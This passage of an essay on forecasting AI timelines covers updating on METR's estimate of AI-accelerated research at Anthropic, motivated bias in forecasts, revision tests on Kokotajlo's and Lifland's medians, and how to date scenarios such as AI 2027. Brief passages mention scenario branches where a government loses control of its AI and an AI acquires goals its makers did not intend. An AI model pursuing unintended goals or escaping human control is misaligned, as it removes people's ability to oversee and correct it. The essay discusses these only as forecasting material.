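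Most of the dates fall within a year of one another, but the six forecasts are not independent. Several use Anthropic's own data or its employees' impressions, so a bias in either would affect them together.

All the authors then forecast that the SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given only a 50% chance of the SAR before 2029. Lifland's forecast moved further. In August, his median for the AC, which comes before the SAR in the model, was 2030 or later, so his SAR median moved at least two years earlier in under three months.

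### How much one report should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster had 90% trust in the model before November, and a speedup this large had a 4% chance under the model and a 30% chance under the rival models she took seriously. By Bayes' rule, the observation multiplies her odds on the model by 4/30, from 9 to 1 down to 1.2 to 1, so her trust falls to about 55%. She should still use the model, but with much less confidence.

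That calculation assumes that AI really is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, but the forecaster has only METR's estimate, which could be too high. The table assumes METR would report such a figure 60% of the time if it were true, and shows how the result changes with the chance she assigns to METR reporting it even if the true figure were lower.

| Chance of a mistaken report of 1.7 | Trust left in the model | Chance that the speedup is real |
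|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 100% |
| 2% | 67% | 68% |
| 5% | 75% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% | 30% |

When the model gives an event a low probability, even a small chance of a mistaken report explains much of the evidence. The numbers are invented, but the choice of row changes the headline forecast. If the SAR has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 when the speedup is real and a 25% chance when it is not, the overall chance is 62% using the second row and 41% using the last.

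After the update, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the probability of the SAR arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility.

Earlier evidence from Anthropic is a good reason to think METR's report is unlikely to be mistaken. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company's central estimate was that AI sped up its research by just under a factor of 2. The public version put the speedup at "not yet" 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an Anthropic document from about six weeks before METR's report that estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who changed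 their timelines dramatically in November should have changed them earlier. On this view, part of the November revision corrected for public evidence that the August forecasts had underweighted.

These earlier figures come from Anthropic, so they support METR's estimate less than outside measurements would. Researchers who studied the question independently had expected a smaller speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

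### Objections to the November forecasts

METR's benchmark result depends heavily on the method of calculation. Reasonable alternative methods gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If 1.4 is the better estimate and AI is responsible for 80% of the gain, AI's contribution is a speedup of about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range.

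The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Lifland originally objected to time horizons because success on tidy test tasks may not carry over to the work of an AI company, and a faster rise on a benchmark index does not resolve that objection.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the update. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. According to Greenblatt's model of research, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments would by itself speed up progress 1.24-fold. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased that growth, because experiments become more valuable when AI makes researchers more productive.

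This objection matters even if AI prompted the extra spending. A speedup from AI labor can compound, because better AI does better research, but extra computing power for experiments speeds up progress only as long as the company can keep buying chips faster than before. The more of Anthropic's acceleration came from chips, the less useful the past year is for predicting 2027.

He also doubts the most striking evidence about labor. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that if the gain were even sevenfold, the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI, and he suspects its researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the newest AI. He converts this into a gain of about 1.3x and an overall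 speedup of only 1.10x to 1.12x.

The OpenAI comparison probably understates AI's total effect because OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, which leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. METR treated Anthropic's polls as very loose evidence. The mid-2028 date in the forecasters' table depends on such self-reports, but the filtered model does not.

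Another problem is that the assessment covers only one company. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that month that its own progress had not sped up significantly. Its capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Tadepalli adds that DeepMind's recent models have caught up with those of its rivals, which would be surprising if AI-driven research were already giving Anthropic a decisive advantage. He concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

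DeepMind's evidence is not entirely clear either. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Only one company needs to reach a milestone, so the SAR could still come sooner if AI is accelerating Anthropic's work alone. But if AI were as powerful a research tool as the 1.7 figure implies, other companies with similar systems should soon show the same effect, so their progress is one of the best tests of METR's estimate.

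The TED-AI forecast also requires converting research ability to general ability. Tadepalli argues that AI able to automate AI research might still lack data from other fields, such as experience of medicine or management, and that METR's report contains no evidence about this. The forecasters had already described their conversion as very rough. So the November evidence supports their SAR dates better than their 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

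Other observers read the report as the forecasters did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the point its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. These readings rely on the same evidence as METR's estimate, so they add little support for it.

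### A provisional score

Lifland's December 2025 override moved the AC median from late 2030 to mid-2032, so it will reduce his error only if the AC arrives after about September 2031. By April 2026 his own median was mid-2030, which means he then thought the override more likely to increase his error than reduce it. If the AC arrives at the end of 2027, the model's late-2030 median will have been about three years too late and his mid-2032 median about four and a half.

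His reason was partly right, because the model did contain a serious mistake. If METR's figure is correct, the model underestimated AI's effect on research, which made its dates too late. The revision that had lowered this estimate accounted for two of the five years the group added to its forecast in December. Fixing the old model's errors was sound practice, but the new estimate of AI's early help with research may have been too low.

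The comparison also makes it harder to judge Lifland's April 2025 override, which the later corrections had seemed to support. If the Superhuman Coder arrives in 2028, the uncorrected model will have been closer, but partly because of a coding error, so a forecaster who scored only the dates would learn to trust a faulty calculation.

Nobody can score Lifland's decision to shorten the stage after AC until an AC exists. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which fits his reasoning only loosely because he based it more on chip production and the wider economy than on Anthropic's research.

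Kokotajlo left his median unchanged, so it was as accurate as the model's. His intuition, which he mostly set aside, now looks better. *AI 2027* had the Superhuman Coder arriving in March 2027, so the delay of a year or two that he intuited would have put it in 2028 or early 2029, closer than late 2029 to what he and his colleagues expect now. This is a single case, and Kokotajlo has an unusually good record, but it suggests that he gave the model too much weight when its main input, the time horizon an AC would need, was largely a guess.

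The tests he wrote down were more useful than his median forecast. The slowdown he considered more likely than not has yet to appear. In September 2026, Anthropic alone was bringing in about twice as much revenue as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI combined had been at the end of 2025, which ruled out his slow case. The group also used coding uplift as he had proposed, and made this their preferred method in August. Each test pointed to earlier dates, and he moved his forecast earlier each time.

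The November forecasts can be checked sooner than any of these. If 2027 ends without a SAR, that will count much more against forecasters who gave it a 90% probability than against those who gave 60%, since well-calibrated forecasts of 60% are wrong 40% of the time. But it may be hard to tell whether a SAR has arrived. In December 2025 Kokotajlo feared that METR would have practically stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, because long tasks cost so much to build and test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Scoring the forecasts may then depend on assessments like the one METR made at Anthropic, in which a few people with private access judge how much of the work AI is doing.

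## Motives that bias adjustments and how to detect them

Many people who judge how fast AI is improving work for AI companies, campaign about AI or have already published their own date, so they may gain from an early or a late forecast. A single motivated adjustment is hard to recognize because the forecaster can usually find a plausible reason for it. Economists have learned more by comparing the errors in large collections of forecasts with what each forecaster stood to gain.

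### Publicity and reputation

A firm benefits when its economist's forecasts are accurate, and also from press coverage when its economist makes the best forecast of the year. Laster, Bennett and Geoum's *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* models how the wish for publicity changes what forecasters publish. In the model, all forecasters know the same probabilities, and those who predict the correct figure share a prize.

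Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth has a 30% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 4%. If they all forecast 2%, each can expect 0.3% of a prize shared by those who are right, while anyone who switches to 4% has a 10% chance of winning all of it. If only publicity matters, forecasters keep switching until 30 of them forecast 2% and 10 forecast 4%, when each can expect 1% of the prize. Their published forecasts would then differ widely even though they all believe the same thing.

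Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 firms made between 1976 and 1995. Forecasts by independent consultants, who need publicity most, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Those by industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed by only 0.37 points. Deviating from the consensus did not improve accuracy, since the consensus was more accurate than 37 of the 38 firms with long records. The consultants may also have had poorer information, so publicity may not explain the whole gap.

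Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists made more extreme and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, the change was concentrated among 11 people who had founded consulting firms under their own names. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicted Lamont's results with data from a survey that withholds forecasters' names, and suggested that the surveys' different methods could explain both findings.

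The wish to look well informed can pull forecasts toward the consensus. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains why. Suppose most people expect a milestone in 2035, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2029, and she trusts both equally. Her honest forecast is 2032. Readers who assume she is honest can work backward to 2029, and they will think less of her evidence if 2029 turns out to be far from the truth. She expects the truth to be near 2032, so she wants readers to believe that her evidence pointed there. Publishing mid-2033, halfway between 2032 and 2035, gives that impression. Once readers understand this incentive, her forecasts can no longer convey her evidence exactly.

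Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, estimated which incentive was stronger among economists whom *Business Week* surveyed from 1972 to 2004. An honest forecaster would have given private information a weight of 0.13 and public information the rest. The economists gave private information a weight of 0.27, which suggests that they exaggerated their differences from the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same pattern, so the result is better evidence of exaggeration than of its motive. The link to self-interest is clearer among stock analysts, because a study they cite found that more optimistic analysts had more successful careers even after allowing for accuracy.

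According to research by Önkal and Gönül cited in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, forecasters may also adjust a model's output to feel that the forecast is theirs or to justify their role. An AI forecaster with her own newsletter or research group is in much the same position as the independent consultants. She gets little attention for agreeing with everyone else, and people don't need her to run a model they can run themselves.

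### Budgets and building costs

Governments benefit more directly from particular forecasts. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries.

| Forecast made | Average overestimate of the budget balance | Average overestimate of economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
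| Two years ahead | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| Three years ahead | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

Honest errors also get larger further ahead, but they should still average about zero. Frankel's explanation is that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. This is worrying for anyone forecasting AI over decades. In 2001 the White House forecast budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped persuade Congress to cut taxes. The outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

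Deficit rules made the bias worse. Euro countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and their forecasts were even more optimistic than those of other countries. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most of the governments that broke the limit forecast every year until the crisis of 2010 that they would soon be back under it. A government that has promised to meet a target can appear to meet it by changing its forecast. Forecasts can also be biased toward pessimism. Frankel mentions that Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target.

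Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, concluded that lying was the best explanation for low cost estimates, though they did not claim final proof. They examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and found that 86% cost more than the estimate officials had used when deciding to build. The average overrun was 28%, ranging from 20% for roads to 45% for rail. They argued that honest mistakes would produce overestimates about as often as underestimates.

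One-sided errors rule out pure chance, but they can still be honest. If officials choose among many proposals partly on cost, they tend to pick those whose costs the estimators happened to underestimate. The chosen projects will then run over budget even if nobody lied.

### Reluctance to revise

Some forecasters are slow to change a published forecast that they know is out of date. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus tested whether forecasters use news as soon as it arrives. If they do, one revision should not help predict the next. He found that successive revisions tended to go in the same direction, so forecasters were adjusting too slowly. For example, an economist whose news justifies cutting a growth forecast from 3% to 1.5% might cut it by half a point in each of three months.

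Forecasters sometimes delay an update deliberately. On March 13, 2017, the US National Weather Service was forecasting 18 to 24 inches (46 to 61 cm) of snow for New York City the next day. That afternoon, computer models showed that the city would probably get much less. The forecasters kept the higher figure because they feared that changing the forecast would make people stop taking a dangerous storm seriously. Central Park got 7.6 inches (19 cm), although places further inland had very heavy snow. As with the official path for Hurricane Lowell, the published number was no longer the forecasters' best estimate.

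The forecasters gained nothing from this choice, but over many forecasts it would look like bias, because they would overestimate snow more often than they underestimated it. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) showed in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that standard tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who considers errors in one direction worse. Someone forecasting AI timelines who worries most about people being unprepared could produce a similarly one-sided record.

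Later research complicates Nordhaus's finding. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that average forecasts move too little in response to news, but that individual forecasters move too much. The average can move slowly even when no forecaster is reluctant to update, because each has seen only part of the news. A gradual shift in the median AI timeline across surveys is therefore poor evidence that the experts surveyed are reluctant to update. An expert publishing her own timeline may be more likely to overreact to an impressive new system.

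### Who gains from early and late AI dates

The table lists some motives that could bias an AI forecast. An incentive alone is only grounds for suspicion.

| Who | Date that would help | Why | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies raising money | Early | Investors pay more for a product that seems close | Some evidence of early forecasts, none that money is the reason |
| AI companies facing regulation | Late | Distant dangers make new rules seem less urgent | Suspicion only |
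| Safety campaigners | Early | Urgency attracts attention and donations | Suspicion only |
| Safety campaigners | Late | An early date that fails would cost them credibility | Suspicion only |
| Skeptics | Late | Their reputation depends on progress being slow | Some evidence of late forecasts, none that reputation is the reason |
| Authors with a year in their title | The year in the title | Moving away from it looks like an admission of error | Suspicion only, with some evidence against it |
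| Forecasters whose colleagues expect AGI soon | Early | Agreeing with colleagues is comfortable | One forecaster's own account |

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance by early 2027. It also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025, which had not happened. These forecasts suited a company that was raising money, but overconfidence could also have produced them.

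Independence did not guarantee accuracy either. The Redwood analysis relied on a trend in which METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach about 3 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours in May. Anthropic's forecast is still unresolved, because the analysis proposed judging it false only if, at the start of July 2027, AI still clearly lacked the abilities it predicted.

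Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, both moved their dates away from 2027 during 2025, although journalists were bound to notice. This gives some reason to doubt that the title biased their forecasts. Kokotajlo also seems to have believed his early dates. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need some money within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at about 50%. Sincerity does not rule out motivated adjustment, however, since people can come to believe what suits them.

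Social influence has the most direct evidence. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and according to the AI Futures Project, he attributes this at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. His account doesn't make clear whether they gave him good arguments or he drifted toward the views of people he liked.

Selection can bias a whole field even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose 1,000 people estimate when AGI will arrive, and their errors cancel out. If the 100 with the earliest dates go to work on AI because they think it is urgent, the average date within the field will be too early. Lifland used to allow for this. In 2021, when his median for transformative AI was about 2060, he generally assumed that people in AI and AI safety were biased toward short timelines or selected for them.

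That assumption was reasonable, but knowing the direction of the bias doesn't establish how large the discount should be. In July 2022 he moved his median to 2050 after progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks had surprised him. That year's forecasting tournament also gives little support for a large discount, since experts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks less than superforecasters did. Skeptics are self-selected too, because people who already doubt that AGI is near are more likely to write essays arguing that it is far away. A discount for selection makes most sense when a forecaster knows only what other people concluded. Once she has checked their argument or run their model, how they came to hold the view matters much less.

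### The test for predictable revisions

Outsiders can use Nordhaus's idea to look for bias before a milestone arrives. An honest probability already accounts for any change the forecaster expects to make, so her revisions should average about zero over a long record, and an increase should not make another increase more likely.

The revision test uses only the forecasts themselves. Ottaviani and Sørensen use a related property, that an honest forecast is uncorrelated with its own error, but nobody can measure the error of an AGI forecast until AGI arrives.

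The test for predictable revisions works exactly for the probability of arrival by a fixed date, but only roughly for a median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2050, and she will learn which is true next year. Her median today is 2030. Next year it will be 2030 with 60% probability or 2050 with 40% probability, so on average it will move eight years later, even though she is honest. Her probability of arrival by 2040 passes the test, because it is 60% today and will become either 100% or 0%, which averages 60%.

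A median forecast also moves later as time passes without AGI. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, each year without it pushes the median back by one year.

### Two forecasters' medians, 2018 to January 2026

The AI Futures Project's collection of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians goes back to 2018. A month in parentheses shows which part of the period a forecast dates from.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
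|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 (August) | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

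Kokotajlo revised his median eight times, moving it earlier four times and then later four times. Lifland moved his earlier five times and then later twice, not counting a half-year change in January 2026 that appears only if "2035" is read as the middle of that year. Of the 13 revisions that followed an earlier one, 11 went in the same direction as the one before. If continuing and reversing were equally likely, 11 or more would do so only about 1% of the time. At first sight, this pattern suggests that both men updated their forecasts too slowly.

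But the 13 cases are not independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland watched the same events, talked to each other and worked on the same model. Taken separately, Kokotajlo's record would occur by chance about 6% of the time and Lifland's about 11%. The forecasts also aren't probabilities for a fixed date, so some of the drift could be honest. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, a year passing without AGI can account for about one of the three and a half years by which Kokotajlo's median moved later during 2025.

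The definition of AGI also changed between forecasts, and the largest changes in the forecasts are the least reliable. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a guess at the median he would have had in 2018, when he gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. His 2030 comes from a post about the "point of no return", which need not coincide with AGI, so the 20-year move during 2020 may partly reflect a change of question. Lifland's 2060 was for transformative AI, and one of Kokotajlo's later entries was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

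Even a reliable pattern of slow revision would not reveal a motive. A wish for early dates cannot explain why both men moved theirs later in 2025, and a wish to protect an old forecast would have slowed their revisions in both directions. The pattern also would not help much in predicting their next revision. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, found that statistical rules that seem to predict economists' errors often fail on new data. Someone who had extrapolated from Kokotajlo's four moves toward earlier dates would have wrongly predicted that his fifth would also be earlier.

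### Safeguards

Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he made two revisions that together moved his median from 2050 to 2035. If he had written down his reasons, he and others could have checked whether they held up.

In Goodwin's experiment, forecasters made fewer harmful changes when they had to give a reason for each one. To guard against motive as well, a forecaster should write down the reason for an override and its size before she sees the model's result. If she sees the date first and dislikes it, she can keep looking for reasons until she reaches a date she is comfortable with. The AI Futures forecasters similarly set their inputs without looking at results. This precaution protects only partly, because a forecaster knows without running the model that a shorter doubling time brings the date forward.

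In 2000 Chile gave the most important judgments behind its budget, the estimates of long-run trends, to independent expert panels insulated from political pressure. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not overly optimistic afterward, even in booms. This is one country's experience, but AI forecasters could easily copy the design. An outside panel could estimate the time horizon or coding uplift that an Automated Coder needs, without knowing what date its answer implies.

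Forecasters should keep the same records of changes to inputs as of changes to the output. If a forecaster alters four inputs between versions and the median moves a year earlier, she should rerun the old model with each change alone and publish the four effects, much as Norges Bank publishes the effect of its judgment on its interest rate forecast. Each change may look reasonable by itself, but if nearly all her discretionary changes over several versions move the date toward the one she would prefer, she should look for evidence she has neglected on the other side.

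Anonymity removes the rewards of standing out and the embarrassment of being wrong in public, but it also removes credit and blame. Marinovic and colleagues report that economists often submit the same numbers to anonymous surveys that they publish. They also found that forecasts were more spread out in the anonymous Philadelphia survey than in a public one, the opposite of what one would expect if publicity caused the spread. The Philadelphia survey gives each forecaster a permanent code number, so researchers can score a person's record without knowing the name, and AI surveys could do the same.

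Finally, forecasters should record both the model's forecast and their own as probabilities for fixed dates, then score them later. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 and the forecaster lowers it to 20%. If one arrives by then, the squared errors are 0.49 for the model and 0.64 for her. If not, they are 0.09 and 0.04. One result is weak evidence about her judgment and no evidence about her motives. She can learn more from her adjustments to forecasts of quantities such as time horizons, which can be scored sooner, if she scores upward and downward changes separately. If adjustments toward outcomes she wants keep making her forecasts worse while adjustments toward outcomes she doesn't want improve them, as happened with the sales planners' increases and decreases, she has good evidence that her wishes are affecting her forecasts.

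## How to date a scenario and present its uncertainty

Even a forecaster whose wishes haven't influenced her forecast has to choose dates to turn it into a scenario, though her distribution may span decades. Readers will mostly remember the year in the title. She can use the most likely year or the median, write several scenarios with different dates, or leave the year out of the title.

### The mode or the median

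The table shows how three possible headline dates would perform for the invented distribution whose mode is 2027 and whose median is the end of 2030.

| Year in the title | Chance of arrival in that year | Within one year of it | Within two years of it | Later than that year, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (mode) | 15% | 35% | 44% | 77% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% | 51% | 65% |
| 2030 (median) | 7% | 22% | 39% | 49% |

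The mode is the year most likely to be exactly right, about twice as likely as the median. The median is as likely to be too early as too late, and it gives the smallest average error if every extra year of error is equally bad. The year 2028 would suit a writer who only hopes to come within a year or two, though it is neither the mode nor the median.

The mode also makes for a more natural story. A median of 2030 partly reflects futures in which something goes wrong, such as a war over Taiwan or a shortage of training data. A writer who sets her story in 2030 has to pick one of these delays, and each is unlikely by itself. Similarly, a project manager may list steps that add up to four months but expect the project to take six because something usually goes wrong. Her list helps a colleague check her reasoning, but the six-month estimate is more useful to a customer.

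An early date also works as a warning. A 23% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is high enough to justify preparing, and a scenario set in 2030 would leave that possibility out.

But most people who see a title, like the customer, take the year as a prediction, and in the example this prediction will probably be wrong. The mode is also a poor guide to how a forecast is changing. If 2027 has a 9.0% chance and 2031 has 8.8%, a small change to one input can move the mode by four years. The mode can also stay the same while the rest of the forecast shifts, as nearly happened when corrections pushed the April 2025 model's medians back by more than a year.

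Lifland has argued that depicting the mode is fair if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the author is open about it. *AI 2027* meets the first condition. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about one future in five would move at least that quickly. But the percentile range rules out very little, since in the invented distribution it allows any date from mid-2027 to late 2044. Readers therefore depend mostly on the author's openness, which at launch consisted of a footnote on the scenario's website and the subtitle of Alexander's post, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

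If 2027 ends without the milestone, the author may also lose credibility, and many people may dismiss the rest of the scenario, including its account of the dangers. One reply is that nobody will mind a slightly wrong date if AI has obviously changed the world by then, and that a title with 2029 in it would have done no better if progress has stalled. This reply doesn't cover the futures in which the milestone arrives a few years late. In the invented distribution, it has a 39% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2032, and the title would then look wrong during the years when people most needed the warning.

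Lifland and colleagues now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, so the title of AI 2027 may turn out to be right. That would be luck, and it would not make the mode a good headline date, because in April 2025 they thought a later date more likely than not.

The choice between the mode and the median should depend on where the year appears. Inside a story, the mode is a reasonable date if the author says how likely it is. In a title, where the year stands alone, the median is better because people will treat the year as what the author expects. An author who wants to tell the most likely story can give it a title without a year.

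### Building a story from likely steps

"Mode" can also describe a way of writing a scenario, in which the author repeatedly writes down what is most likely to happen next until the story ends. Kokotajlo and colleagues used a looser version of this method to write *AI 2027* one period at a time. A scenario written this way need not end in the most likely year.

Suppose a milestone requires four stages in a row, and each has a 70% chance of taking six months and a 30% chance of taking 18. A scenario built from the most likely outcome at each stage reaches the milestone after two years. But the chance that all four stages take six months is only 0.7⁴, or 24%. The chance that exactly one takes 18 months is 41%, so the most likely arrival time is three years, which is also the median.

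Lifland's own forecasts show a similar effect. He told AXRP that his medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were three years apart, although his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because both the wait for the first milestone and the gap to the second have long late tails. A writer who added 1.25 years to his Automated Coder median would date TED-AI almost two years before his median for it.

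Choosing the most likely event each time also leaves out surprises. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The chance that it happens at least once from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%, but a writer who picks the most likely outcome each month will never include it. He thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few such events, but adding one makes a scenario easy to criticize, since that exact event is unlikely. Leaving out surprises can make a scenario too fast or too slow, because a war would delay AI and a new training method would speed it up.

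Which step is most likely also depends on how the writer divides up the possibilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an AI has the goals its makers intended, and a 10% chance of each of six other sets of goals. The intended goals are the most likely single outcome, but the AI will probably have different ones. Lifland says he and his co-authors dealt with this by choosing the broad outcome first and then a specific version of it. He recalls giving the exact goals the AI has in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

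A workshop that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran early in the project used a better procedure. Participants first chose their median or modal year for superintelligence, then wrote a story in which it arrived that year. They were asked to aim for a story at least as likely as any other with similar detail. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with them, reproduces the instructions in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*.

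Choosing the likeliest detailed story would not produce a good date by itself, so a writer needs to fix the date first and then look for the likeliest story that ends there. In the four-stage example, the likeliest story is the one in which every stage is quick. It has a 24% chance, compared with 10% for the story in which only the second stage is slow, but it ends a year too early. Three years is the likeliest date only because four different stories lead to it.

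### Several scenarios, or no year in the title

In Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the Superhuman Coder arrives in 2032, and the story then splits into a fast and a slow branch. In the fast branch, superintelligence follows within months, and the United States gets there first but loses control of its AI. In the slow branch, China reaches superintelligence in 2035 and keeps control. Dean recommends setting the branches at the 30th and 70th percentiles of how fast AI might go from automated coding to automated research.

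The two branches show his uncertainty about how fast the last stage goes, but not about when it starts. *AI 2027* had the same limitation, since its two endings begin from the same events in 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the authors worried a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. A single date can also make a forecast seem more certain than it is.

A forecaster could instead write stories for her 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile. With the invented distribution, these would take place in 2027, 2030 and 2050, and readers would see that an early arrival and a wait of decades are both serious possibilities. Three full-length scenarios would be too much work for most authors, since *AI 2027* took more than a year. A shorter version is feasible, since Dean wrote his in three days, though he warns that it is not very well researched.

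Scenarios can also describe different causes without giving a year. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five scenarios, each with two possible endings. They differ in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one actor or many control the technology. Scenarios without dates can't turn out to be too early or too late, but they give less help to someone deciding when to prepare. Giving each scenario a probability and a median date would make the set more useful.

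Kokotajlo has said that, in hindsight, *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been a better title than *AI 2027*. It might have attracted fewer readers, and it would have overstated the scenario's coverage of superintelligence, which is limited to a few paragraphs. But it would not have given newspapers a date to compare with later forecasts.

The year in a scenario's title is not always a forecast. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction", but someone who knows only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could conclude that its forecast had slipped by 13 years. The date in the scenario that comes closest to a forecast is 2030, when superintelligence would have arrived without the delay.

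### What happened with climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about how to present the uncertainty of scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a set of scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions. It gave them no probabilities and said there was "no single most likely" scenario.

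The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people must assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. He argued that if experts do not supply probabilities, policymakers will have to make up their own with less knowledge. Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely, because future emissions depend on what people decide, so nobody can estimate their probability as if they were a repeated physical experiment.

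Fifteen days after that reply appeared, Wigley and a co-author (2001) published a probability range for global warming, which required probabilities for the emissions scenarios. The IPCC had given none, so they treated all 35 scenarios as equally likely, though nobody had argued that they were. An AI group that publishes three scenarios without probabilities should expect readers to give each a one-third chance, or to give nearly all the probability to the most vivid one.

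Grubler and Nakicenovic were still right that choices matter. AI forecasters can allow for this by giving probabilities that assume a particular policy. For example, they might give a 50% chance of a milestone by 2030 if governments do not slow AI down, and separately estimate how likely a slowdown is. The recent AI Futures forecasts take the first step by assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

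A later climate scenario, RCP8.5, caused trouble because people assigned it the wrong probability. In it, emissions keep rising quickly through the century. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many researchers and journalists described it as "business as usual", the future to expect if nobody acted. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged them to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. One of their objections was that RCP8.5 required coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100.

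Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 for nearer dates in *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020). They found that it matched past emissions more closely than the alternatives did, and concluded that it was the most appropriate scenario for assessing risks up to 2050. They and the scenario's critics could both be right, because a pathway can fit the next 30 years and be implausible by 2100. Similarly, a scenario like *AI 2027* could be right about 2025 and wrong about 2027.

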